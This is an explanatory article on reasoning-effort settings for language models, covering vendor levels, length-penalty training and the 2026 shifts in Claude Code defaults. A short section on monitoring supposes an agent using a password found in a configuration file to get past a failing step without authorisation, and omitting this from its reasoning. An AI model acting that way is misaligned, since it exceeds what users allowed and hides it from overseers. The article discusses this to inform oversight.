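# Reasoning-effort settings for language models: cost, reliability and oversight in long agent tasks

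## What a reasoning-effort setting controls

A reasoning-effort setting controls how much a language model thinks and works before it answers or acts. The user, or the software that calls the model, picks a named level such as low, medium or high and sends it with the request. Anthropic calls the setting `effort` for its Claude models, OpenAI calls it `reasoning.effort` for its GPT models, and Google calls it `thinking_level` for its Gemini models. The setting matters most for long agent tasks, because the level changes what a run costs, how long it takes and how much of its own work the agent checks.

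### Tokens, reasoning and agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, explains that the model produces one token, appends it to the text so far and runs the whole computation again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model. This loop accounts for most of the waiting time and output cost. The effort level influences the number of passes, while the choice of model fixes the price of each one.

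A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its answer or next action. This reasoning is called the chain of thought (CoT), and the tokens in it are reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI, a single request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Vendors bill them as output even when the user cannot see them.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. At each step the model can write a tool call, a structured block of text that names a tool, such as a file reader or a command line, and gives its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing the failing tests for a file named `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It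 reads the file and its test file, edits the code, and reruns the tests. All three pass, and it reports that the bug is fixed.

Suppose the same agent gets the same job at two effort levels. Both runs are illustrations based on tendencies that Anthropic describes. At low effort, the model may write little or no reasoning. It combines several operations into one command, edits the first line that looks wrong, reruns the three tests and replies with one sentence. If the failure depends on a file it has not opened, it is more likely to ask the user for context than to look for the file.

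At high effort, the agent starts with a plan, which might include three hypotheses about the cause. It opens the other files that import `auth.ts`, makes the edit, runs the whole test suite as well as the three failing tests, and ends with a summary of what it changed. The plan can shrink as the agent works. In Hallie's example, the first check in a debugging plan finds the bug, so the model drops the other two hypotheses. Hallie also shows a high-effort path with roughly seven times the tokens of a low-effort one, but this is a drawing of one prompt with no stated method, so it is not a reliable basis for a budget.

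### The levels on offer

The possible settings, from lowest to highest, are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. No model in the table below offers all seven. The Claude and GPT entries show the settings available in November 2026, and the Gemini entries come from Google's *Gemini thinking* as of September 2026.

| Model | Levels |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
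| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | low, medium, high, max |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high |

An OpenAI model set to `none` answers without reasoning first. Google's nearest equivalent is `minimal`, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as being as close as possible to a zero budget. At the other end, Anthropic intends `xhigh` for agent and coding runs of more than thirty minutes, with token budgets in the millions. Its `max` setting removes any constraint on token use.

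The lowest settings are disappearing from newer models. GPT-5.6 accepts `none`, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra all reject it. Google dropped `minimal` between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Defaults vary by vendor and model, and most current ones are `medium` or `high`.

### How binding a level is

Anthropic's *Effort*, the reference page for the Claude setting, describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model receives the level as input alongside the prompt, and the level has an effect because the model was trained to work in a particular way at each one. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes its levels as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

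The amount of reasoning therefore still depends on the difficulty of the task. A Claude model at low effort will reason about a hard enough problem, though less than it would at high effort. Hallie says that a high level generally does not inflate the work on a simple task. A hard bug at low effort could easily use more tokens than a trivial one at high effort.

A high effort level does not guarantee reasoning at every step. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after new user input typically carries most of the reasoning. Later requests that only process tool results can have none, even at xhigh and max, and the amount per request tends to fall as a conversation grows longer. In a run of several hours at max, the model may therefore issue some commands without any reasoning before them.

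The same level name can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking on each. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Claude Opus 4.7 follows the lower levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 does, and limits its work to what the user asked for. Vendors do not share a common scale. For these reasons, Anthropic advises users who change models to run a new effort sweep, running the same tasks at several levels and comparing success, cost and time.

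### Controls that look similar

Several other settings also affect how much a model writes, and people often confuse them with effort.

A thinking-token budget is the number of tokens that the user sets for reasoning alone. Older Claude models take a budget of at least 1,024 tokens through the `budget_tokens` parameter, and Gemini 2.5 Pro takes one between 128 and 32,768. Neither budget is a strict cap. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls it a target, which the model may stop well short of, and Google Cloud calls its version a soft limit. Both companies have since moved to named levels. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject a request that sets a thinking budget, and Gemini 3 models return an error if a request contains both a budget and a level. Claude models with a fixed budget reason on every request, but under the newer arrangement they can skip reasoning on easy ones.

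A hard output limit (`max_tokens` at Anthropic, `max_output_tokens` at OpenAI and Google) is a crude cap on spending. It doesn't make the model use fewer tokens beforehand; generation simply stops when reasoning and visible text together reach the limit. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the user can pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. The limit also applies to each request separately, so an agent run of two hundred requests can stay under it every time and still cost far more than its owner intended.

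Separate settings limit the whole run. Anthropic's software kit for building agents can stop a loop after a set number of tool-use turns or a set amount of spending in dollars. These limits can stop a job partway through. A two-turn limit, for example, would have ended the `auth.ts` job before the edit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token budget for the full loop. The model receives a running countdown of this budget and can use it to end its work in an orderly way.

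Adaptive thinking is a mode in which the amount of reasoning varies by request and can be zero. The mode determines whether the model can reason before answering, and the effort level influences how often and how deeply it does so within that mode. Anthropic's documentation is not quite consistent about how independent the two settings are. Its guide to the agent loop calls effort and thinking independent and says that a user can set max effort with thinking off. That works on Claude Opus 4.8, but the table of models in Anthropic's *Thinking*, which is the safer source, shows that it fails on newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 don't allow thinking to be off at xhigh or max, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 don't allow it to be off at any effort level.

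OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a switch between standard and pro modes. Pro mode performs more model work for each answer, and OpenAI bills all of it at the model's ordinary token rates. The switch is independent of effort, so a request can combine pro mode with medium effort, or standard mode with max effort. A report that a model ran "at high" on OpenAI's service is incomplete unless it also gives the mode.

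### What changes besides thinking

At least for Claude, the reasoning-effort setting controls more than reasoning. Anthropic says that it applies to every token in the response, whether in the reasoning, the tool calls and their arguments, or the text addressed to the user. It works even with thinking off. At lower levels, Claude models make fewer tool calls, combine operations, and act without first explaining what they will do. At higher levels, they tend to make more tool calls, set out a plan, write fuller code comments, and summarise their changes in detail.

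For an agent on a long task, the tool calls probably matter most, because a skipped test leaves a bug in place, while a missing paragraph of reasoning may do no harm. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check when it works from a long agent prompt. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, saw something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) told the model how and when to do web research. The model effectively ignored those instructions at low effort but followed them at medium. This is one company's experience with a model that newer ones have since replaced, but it suggests that when an agent at a low level disregards its instructions, raising the effort one level is an easy thing to try before rewriting the prompt.

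FutureSearch also argues, perhaps overstating the difference, that OpenAI's and Google's settings mainly cap thinking and so differ in kind from Anthropic's. OpenAI describes its parameter as guiding how much the model thinks, but recommends the none level only for tasks that need no chained tool calls, so it evidently expects tool use to vary too. Unlike Anthropic, neither OpenAI nor Google lists what changes outside the reasoning, so users of GPT or Gemini models have to find out by counting tool calls at each level.

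Effort also affects how far an agent goes before it returns to the user. Hallie includes this in the definition of the setting, along with how many files the agent reads and how much it verifies. Raising the level therefore gives the agent more unsupervised steps between human checks, whether or not the person who raised it intended this.

Changing the effort level often does not change reply length, though many users expect it to. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely alters how long replies are, and on Claude Opus 5, a lower level does not reliably shorten them. This seems to conflict with the general statement that effort covers all output, but Anthropic gives its notes on individual models precedence over the general table of levels. For both models, it advises users to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. The length of a final message is therefore not evidence of the effort level or of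 how careful the work was.

Recent Claude models, and GPT models from the GPT-6 series on, let the calling software change the effort level partway through a conversation, so an agent can plan at high effort and handle routine steps at low effort. Anyone who later reads the record of such a run needs to know which level applied to each step.

That reader may be a monitor, which is a second model or a person that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what the agent is doing from the evidence it receives. Changing the effort setting alters both the reasoning and the actions, even where the vendor passes on only a summary of the reasoning. More effort might give the monitor more useful evidence, or only more text to read. Anyone changing the setting therefore has to weigh the effect on the agent's results and on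 their ability to oversee it.

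## How a model is trained to follow an effort level

An effort level usually reaches a language model as a short line in its prompt, such as a request for low reasoning effort. This works because the developer included similar lines in the training prompts and rewarded a different amount of work for each one. A model without this training might respond a little, as it would to any request to be brief, but it would not have distinct levels. After training, the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) can produce several levels of effort, and the text in the prompt selects one.

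### Rewarding the answer

The model first has to learn to reason. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces the usual training method to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output, on problems whose answers a program can check. For math problems, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for coding problems, it compiles the code or runs tests on it. A correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

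In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The training software scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. This repeats over a large set of problems.

The score depends on the final answer and its format, and the reasoning isn't scored directly. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring the intermediate steps, which is called process supervision, but found that it didn't help. The reasoning still grows longer during training. On hard problems, attempts that happen to include a check or a second approach succeed more often, so training makes checking and backtracking more common.

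Nothing in this reward limits the growth. A correct answer earns 1 whether it took 300 tokens or 30,000.

### Charging for length

The simplest way to create effort levels is to subtract a charge for each reasoning token and let the level set the charge:

$$R = c - \lambda(e) \times n$$

Here *R* is the reward, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of reasoning tokens, and λ(*e*) is the penalty per token at effort level *e*. As an illustration, suppose the penalty is 0.00005 at high effort and 0.0005 at low effort.

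| Answer | Reward at high effort | Reward at low effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens, correct | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| 800 tokens, wrong | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| 800 tokens, correct | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The long correct answer scores much higher than the short wrong one at high effort. At low effort, it scores lowest, and only the short correct answer has a positive score.

The model can't predict with certainty which attempts will succeed, so what it learns depends on how much extra reasoning improves the chance of success. At high effort, going from 800 to 3,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.11, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 11 percentage points. At low effort, the same increase adds a penalty of 1.10, which no gain in accuracy could justify because it exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

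The short correct answer has the best score in both columns, so high effort doesn't reward length for its own sake. If Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way, this would explain Hallie's observation that a high effort level generally doesn't increase the work done on a simple task.

In the low-effort column, if a problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve, a quick wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so a strong penalty can teach the model to give up. One remedy is to cap the total deduction. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, any cap below 1 ensures that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead reduces the penalty on correct answers to hard problems, multiplying it by *s*^γ, where *s* is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. With γ at 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves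 in one attempt out of four receives a quarter of the usual penalty.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 in alternating phases with and without a token budget, because a fixed budget can leave a model good at short solutions but unable to benefit from more tokens. According to Raschka, the budget applied only to problems that the model already solved often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, the method cut tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores.

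### Setting a target length

A developer can also train a model to hit a requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence such as "Think for 3,000 tokens" to each problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their reward was:

$$R = c - \alpha \times |n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

The penalty now grows with the distance from the target in either direction, at a rate α of 0.0003 per token. With a target of 3,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 if it is 3,000 tokens long and 0.34 if it is 800. With a target of 800, the two scores swap. Accuracy nearly always outweighs length, because a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one of exactly the right length unless it misses the target by more than about 3,333 tokens.

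This reward has an odd side effect. A model that solves the problem in 800 tokens gains by writing another 2,200, even if they add nothing. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the target as a maximum:

$$R = c \times \text{clip}(\alpha \times (n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The clip function keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5, a correct answer well below it scores up to 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer that runs slightly over the limit loses some of its score but still gets more than 0.

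The first version, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, missed its length targets by about 3% on average in mathematics, which it was trained on, and by 20 to 40% in other subjects. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the technique in a much larger project, with about 300 training steps on the exact-length reward, then about 100 on the maximum-length reward, and five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

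*E1*, a paper on effort control, points out that users have to know how hard a problem is before they can choose a token target. A relative level such as medium lets the model decide how long to reason. This matters for an agent on a long task because nobody knows at the start how much reasoning the fortieth step will need.

### What open-weight developers disclose

The most detailed public account comes from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, DeepSeek describes an effort value *b* from 1 to 100 that goes into the system prompt. During training, the model writes several answers to each problem at several values of *b*. The software compares answers only with others at the same value, so a short answer at low effort never competes with a long one at high effort. The length penalty is:

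$$-\min\{C_{\max},\ k(b) \times \ell / L_{\text{norm}}\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp(-(b - b_{\min})/\tau)$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L*<sub>norm</sub> is a reference length and *C*<sub>max</sub> is the cap on the deduction. The weight *k*(*b*) starts at *k*₀ for the lowest trained level and shrinks as effort rises. Each increase of τ in the effort value cuts the weight to about 37% of its previous value. If τ were 25 and the trained levels ran from 25 to 100, the weight at level 100 would be about 5% of *k*₀. DeepSeek gives the formula but not the values it used.

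The model also responds sensibly to effort values between the trained ones. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased its success rate from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. Across the benchmarks, output grew roughly 2.5-fold. Values of 60 to 80 gave most of the top setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens.

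DeepSeek says that effort control learned on single answers carries over to long agent runs, where it governs how much the model explores and verifies. That claim is hard to assess because, according to the same report, DeepSeek also applied the effort training to multi-step agent tasks. The results show that the setting works on agent tasks, but not whether that control carried over from single answers.

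DeepSeek's penalty counts reasoning tokens and has no separate term for tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026), a research method for agents, penalises the calls directly. It estimates how many calls each task needs and compares the agent's calls with that estimate. One call counts as a third of the estimate on a task that needs three calls, but a tenth on a task that needs ten. An effort tag in the prompt, low or high, sets how strongly the reward penalises excess calls. This is one way an effort level could come to control actions as well as reasoning, as Anthropic says Claude's does.

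Other developers train separate models and then combine them into one. For its V4 models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialists for three modes: no thinking, high and max. Each mode had its own length penalty and context window, the most text the model can handle at once. DeepSeek then combined the specialists into one model by distillation, in which the final model writes its own text and training moves its next-token probabilities towards a specialist's. *ORBIT* (2026) presents a research version of the same method.

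Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, with a stricter rule. According to Raschka's summary of the *Kimi K3* (2026) technical report, a correct answer on a simple checkable task scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, but any answer over the token budget scores −1. Under a budget of 1,000 tokens, the 3,000-token correct answer from the table above would score lower than the 800-token wrong one. Moonshot first trained max-effort specialists for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then lowered the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions of each. It then distilled the nine specialists into one model.

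Developers can also teach effort levels through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample responses. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Ultra a medium-effort mode this way, using reasoning generated by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at its own medium setting. About 2.5% of the prompts in later reinforcement learning used this mode, with rewards adjusted for length. Alibaba's Qwen3 learned an on-off switch for reasoning from examples with and without it. Z.ai's GLM-5 learned from examples to turn reasoning on or off separately for each request in a conversation.

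The leading closed labs publish little about how they train models to follow an effort level. Their documentation describes what the levels do but gives no reward formula, penalty weight or mixture of training examples. OpenAI has not disclosed the effort training even for gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Raschka suspects that both gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 were trained with a combination of examples and length-dependent rewards. This is plausible given what other developers report, but it remains a guess.

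OpenAI does publish gpt-oss's results at each effort level. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored 56.3% at low, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, without tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it scored 47.9%, 52.6% and 62.4%. But more effort did not always help. When the smaller model acted as an airline's customer-service agent in a test, its score rose from 32.0% at low to 42.6% at medium, then fell to 38.0% at high.

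### How the level gets into the prompt

Someone who runs an open-weight model can see how the effort setting reaches the model. The user's software holds a conversation as a list of messages, and a chat template turns the list into the single string of text that the model reads. The effort setting is an argument to the template, which adds the corresponding text to the string.

| Model | What the template adds |
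|---|---|
| gpt-oss | A line in the system prompt giving the effort as low, medium or high |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | A line in the system prompt giving a number from 1 to 100 |
| Inkling | A system message giving a number from 0 to just under 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, medium effort | A phrase in the latest user message asking for efficient reasoning |
| Qwen3 and GLM-5, reasoning off | Markers at the start of the reply that end the reasoning section at once |

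In the last row, the template ends the reasoning section itself, so the model goes straight to its answer. The other entries only give the model an instruction about how much to reason. For example, *Thinking effort*, by Inkling's developer Thinking Machines, states that a value of 0 steers the model towards no reasoning but does not enforce it.

DeepSeek V4's max mode adds a longer instruction, which begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every step and every rejected hypothesis. Raschka points out that pasting this instruction into another model's prompt would not have the same effect. DeepSeek trained the max mode with a smaller length penalty and a longer context window, and the instruction triggers the behavior the model learned in that training.

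A hand-written effort line can also interfere with the one the software inserts. Thinking Machines tells users not to add their own because its software already inserts the message, with a default level of 0.9. When an open-weight agent seems to ignore its effort setting, users can print the final prompt to quickly check whether the effort message is missing or duplicated.

### Why levels shift between models

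Under this kind of training, the length that "high" produces depends on the penalty weights, the tasks and the underlying model, any of which can change between releases, so "high" has no fixed length. A developer may also keep the model and change the names. DeepSeek's V4 report calls its modes Non-think, Think High and Think Max, while vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, says that a later variant labels its levels low, high and max. On V4.1-Flash, low, high and max stand for effort values of 50, 75 and 100, so "low" is the midpoint of the scale.

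Effort labels are also unsafe to compare between developers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested gpt-oss at low, medium and high, DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 at high and max, and Inkling at 0.70 and 0.99. "High" was therefore the highest setting tested for one family and the lowest for two others. A single model can also have more than one scale. Thinking Machines lists six named presets for Inkling, ending at xhigh, and warns that the same names may stand for different values in other companies' interfaces. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists seven, ending at max.

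These shifts are another reason to rerun the effort sweep after changing models, as Anthropic advises. A record of an agent run should include the exact model version and, if the developer makes it available, the numerical value that the effort level corresponds to.

### What a length penalty removes

A length penalty lowers the model's score by the same amount for every token, whatever the token contributes. A sentence that catches an error can still raise the score overall by making the answer correct, but one that only records why the model chose one approach over another lowers it. Training under the penalty therefore favours reasoning that leaves out whatever doesn't improve the score.

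Much of the text that a length penalty removes is unnecessary. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models with an adaptive length penalty and found that it mainly cut repeated self-checks and text written after the model had reached the correct answer. This benefits users who only want the answer, because responses became shorter with little loss of accuracy, including on subjects outside the mathematics used for training.

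A monitor may need some of the missing text. Suppose an agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to get past a failing step. A sentence noting that the user never authorised this would help a monitor, but it wouldn't help the tests pass. The penalty therefore gives the model a small incentive to omit the sentence, and this incentive is strongest at low effort. Measurements are needed to show how much such omissions harm monitoring in practice.

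*BiasTrace* (2026) gives a small example from gpt-oss-120b, using questions designed to reveal social bias. The model's reasoning averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, and it acknowledged bias in 1.5% of cases at low effort and 7.1% at medium. Medium effort also produced fewer biased answers, so the extra reasoning seems to have changed the model's answers too. But the median at low effort was zero tokens, so at least half of the low-effort answers had no reasoning in which the model could have acknowledged bias.

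To prepare Nemotron 3 Ultra for hard token budgets that cut its reasoning short, NVIDIA truncated complete reasoning texts at random points and kept the original final answers. The model learned from these examples to give a good answer even when its reasoning stops early. The written reasoning may then end before the step that would justify the answer, so a monitor could not check that step.

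## Choosing a starting level: the vendors' defaults and their reasons

Many users never choose an effort level, so their requests run at the vendor's default. Anthropic sets this to high for most Claude models. OpenAI usually defaults to medium, as does Google for its recent Flash models.

### Current defaults

Anthropic sets separate defaults for its API, through which other software calls its models, and for Claude Code, its coding agent. The Claude entries below come from Anthropic's reference page on effort and its *Model configuration*. The GPT entries come from OpenAI's guide to reasoning and its *Using GPT-6*, and the Gemini entries come from Google.

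| Where | Models | Default | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Fable 5.2, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5 | high | November 2026 |
| Claude API | Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | medium | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | high | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | medium | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | xhigh | November 2026 |
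| OpenAI API | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | medium | November 2026 |
| Gemini API | 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash | medium | September 2026 |
| Gemini API | 3.1 Pro preview, 3 Flash preview | high | September 2026 |
| Gemini API | 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal | September 2026 |
| Thinking Machines' own software | Inkling (open weights) | 0.9 on a scale from 0 to just under 1 | 2026 |

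OpenAI's two guides give no default for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who runs an agent on those models should set the effort level in the request. Anthropic recommends the same for its own models.

A model's default effort level can differ between the API and Claude Code. Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high in the API but medium in Claude Code, while Opus 4.7 defaults to high in the API and xhigh in Claude Code. A developer who tests a job in Claude Code and then moves it to the API without setting a level may therefore change the effort without noticing.

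According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code (a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job) uses the effort level the user picked for the session only if it runs on the same model as the main conversation. A user could therefore raise the session to xhigh while a subagent on Haiku 5.5 keeps running the tests at medium.

Upgrading the model can also change the effort level, because requests that don't set one run at high on Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises people making this switch to start at medium rather than carry over their old level. But OpenAI advises people moving to GPT-6 to keep their current level wherever the new model supports it. Keeping the level has the advantage of changing only one thing at a time, but the same label can mean a different amount of work on the new model.

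Vendors choose defaults for a typical request. Hallie describes Claude's default as the level at which token use matches what most people would want to spend on a task. OpenAI calls medium a balanced point between latency, performance and cost. These defaults may not suit an unattended run of several hours, which isn't a typical request.

### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

Claude Code's default effort level changed twice in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users then had long delays and heavy token use, and the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen.

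In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less latency on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more within their usage limits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and explained the change in an in-product dialog.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. In response, Anthropic made the setting easier to see by adding startup notices and an effort selector, and it brought back `ultrathink`, a keyword for requesting deeper reasoning on a single turn. Most users still kept the medium setting. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff.

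Opus 4.7 followed on April 16 with a default of xhigh, then a new level. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) recommends xhigh for most agentic coding because it gives the model strong autonomy without the runaway token use that max can cause on long runs. Users who had never set a level moved to xhigh automatically. Someone who always used the latest Opus model and never changed the setting would have gone from high to medium, back to high, then to xhigh and, by November, to medium again on Opus 5.5.

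Not everyone accepted Anthropic's explanation for the March change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic had suffered outages, tightened usage limits at peak hours and announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. A spokesperson said that the company does not degrade its models to serve demand, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that users had complained about token use. Both explanations could be true, since a default that uses fewer tokens makes users' limits last longer and reduces the load on the company's servers. The public evidence doesn't show how much each one influenced the decision.

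The harm from the lower effort is also hard to isolate, because Anthropic introduced two other faults that spring. From March 26 to April 10, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning, overlapping with the last twelve days of the medium default. From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep replies short hurt coding quality, with a 3% drop in one evaluation Anthropic ran.

The most informative complaints are therefore those from March 4 to March 25, when the new default was the only one of the three changes in effect. They began soon after the switch, which suggests that medium effort made a noticeable difference. But Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

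Two of the complaints that Nolan describes are weaker evidence against the lower default than they appear. In an analysis on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, Claude at first read several files before making a change, but later began editing almost at once. It also stopped early more often and asked for unnecessary permission. This behavior resembles low effort, but the shift began in late February, before the default changed. Cherny also disputed part of the analysis, saying that Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from view but had not reduced it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work with effort set to max, so the lower default can't explain it.

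The episode is better evidence about how people use the setting. Most Claude Code users kept medium even after Anthropic showed them notices, and Nolan reports that Pro subscribers could not change the level in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. Someone reviewing another team's agent should therefore find out whether anyone chose its level or whether it was the product's default.

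### The argument from compounding errors

The main argument for a high default on long tasks is that small errors compound. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is then:

$$S = p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, and one that is 99.5% reliable has about a 61% chance. On a 10-step task, the same improvement only raises the chance from 90% to 95%. Halving the error rate has almost the same effect as halving the length of the task.

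A difference between effort levels that barely shows in a short test could therefore determine whether a long run succeeds. This might partly explain why Anthropic measured only a slight loss at medium effort while some users with complex jobs found the product much worse.

However, the formula depends on assumptions that real agents don't meet. The table shows how much the benefit of higher effort changes under different assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

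| Assumptions for a task of 100 steps | Success at lower effort | Success at higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps; higher effort cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5% | 37% | 61% |
| Half the tasks are easy (0.1% error rate) and half are hard (1.9%); higher effort halves both rates | 53% | 67% |
| 1% error rate falls to 0.5%; the agent repairs nine errors out of ten at both levels | 90% | 95% |
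| 1% error rate at both levels; the agent repairs five errors out of ten at lower effort and nine at higher effort | 61% | 90% |
| Half the errors come from missing knowledge; higher effort halves only the rest | 37% | 47% |

Steps are not independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at step 3 may build the next 97 steps on that mistake, while an agent with a simple job may make no errors at all, so errors cluster in the difficult runs. The second row has the same average error rate as the first, but more runs succeed at lower effort, and the gain from higher effort shrinks from 24 percentage points to 14.

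Agents can also recover from errors. A coding agent that breaks something can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. If it repairs nine out of ten errors at every effort level, higher effort adds only five points. But effort also affects how much an agent checks. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Claude tried more edge cases and verified more of its work before answering at higher levels. If an agent skips those checks at low effort, raising the level can help a lot even when the individual steps get no better, as in the fourth row. Some errors can't be repaired, however, such as sending a wrong email or deleting a database that has no backup.

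Finally, higher effort has to prevent the errors the agent actually makes. Hallie recommends raising the effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a refactor partway through, and using a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. Before changing either setting, the user should check whether the prompt was vague or a tool was missing. An agent that doesn't know about a change in a software library will probably repeat its mistake at the max setting, unless the extra effort leads it to look up the documentation.

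More effort can also introduce errors. Anthropic warns that the max setting is prone to overthinking, and the smaller gpt-oss model did worse at high effort than at medium in its airline test. If the additional tool calls lengthen a run from 100 steps to 150, and each step still has a 0.5% chance of ruining the run, the chance of success falls from 61% to 47%. That estimate is pessimistic, since many of the extra steps only read files or run tests.

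The compounding argument is therefore a good reason to test a higher level on long tasks, especially when the agent tends to skip checks and nobody else will catch its mistakes. It isn't enough to determine which level to use, because that depends on error rates that aren't in the vendors' guides.

### The case for medium

Latency is the most obvious reason to choose medium, and it led Anthropic to change the default in March. Google also warns that at high effort a Gemini model may take significantly longer to produce the first token of its visible answer. This argument applies mainly to interactive work, because a delay matters much less when a job runs overnight than when someone is waiting at a screen.

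Usage limits affect both kinds of work. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* warns subscribers that they will reach their limits sooner at higher effort. On a long task, an agent that checks everything but reaches the limit two-thirds of the way through may leave less usable work than one that finishes at medium effort.

Billing alone doesn't explain Anthropic's default effort levels. Extra reasoning costs a vendor money when customers pay a fixed subscription fee, but brings in revenue when an API bills by the token. A vendor guided only by billing would therefore set a lower default for subscribers than for API users. Sonnet 5.5 fits this pattern, with medium in Claude Code and high on the API, but the order is reversed for Opus 4.7, with xhigh in Claude Code and high on the API.

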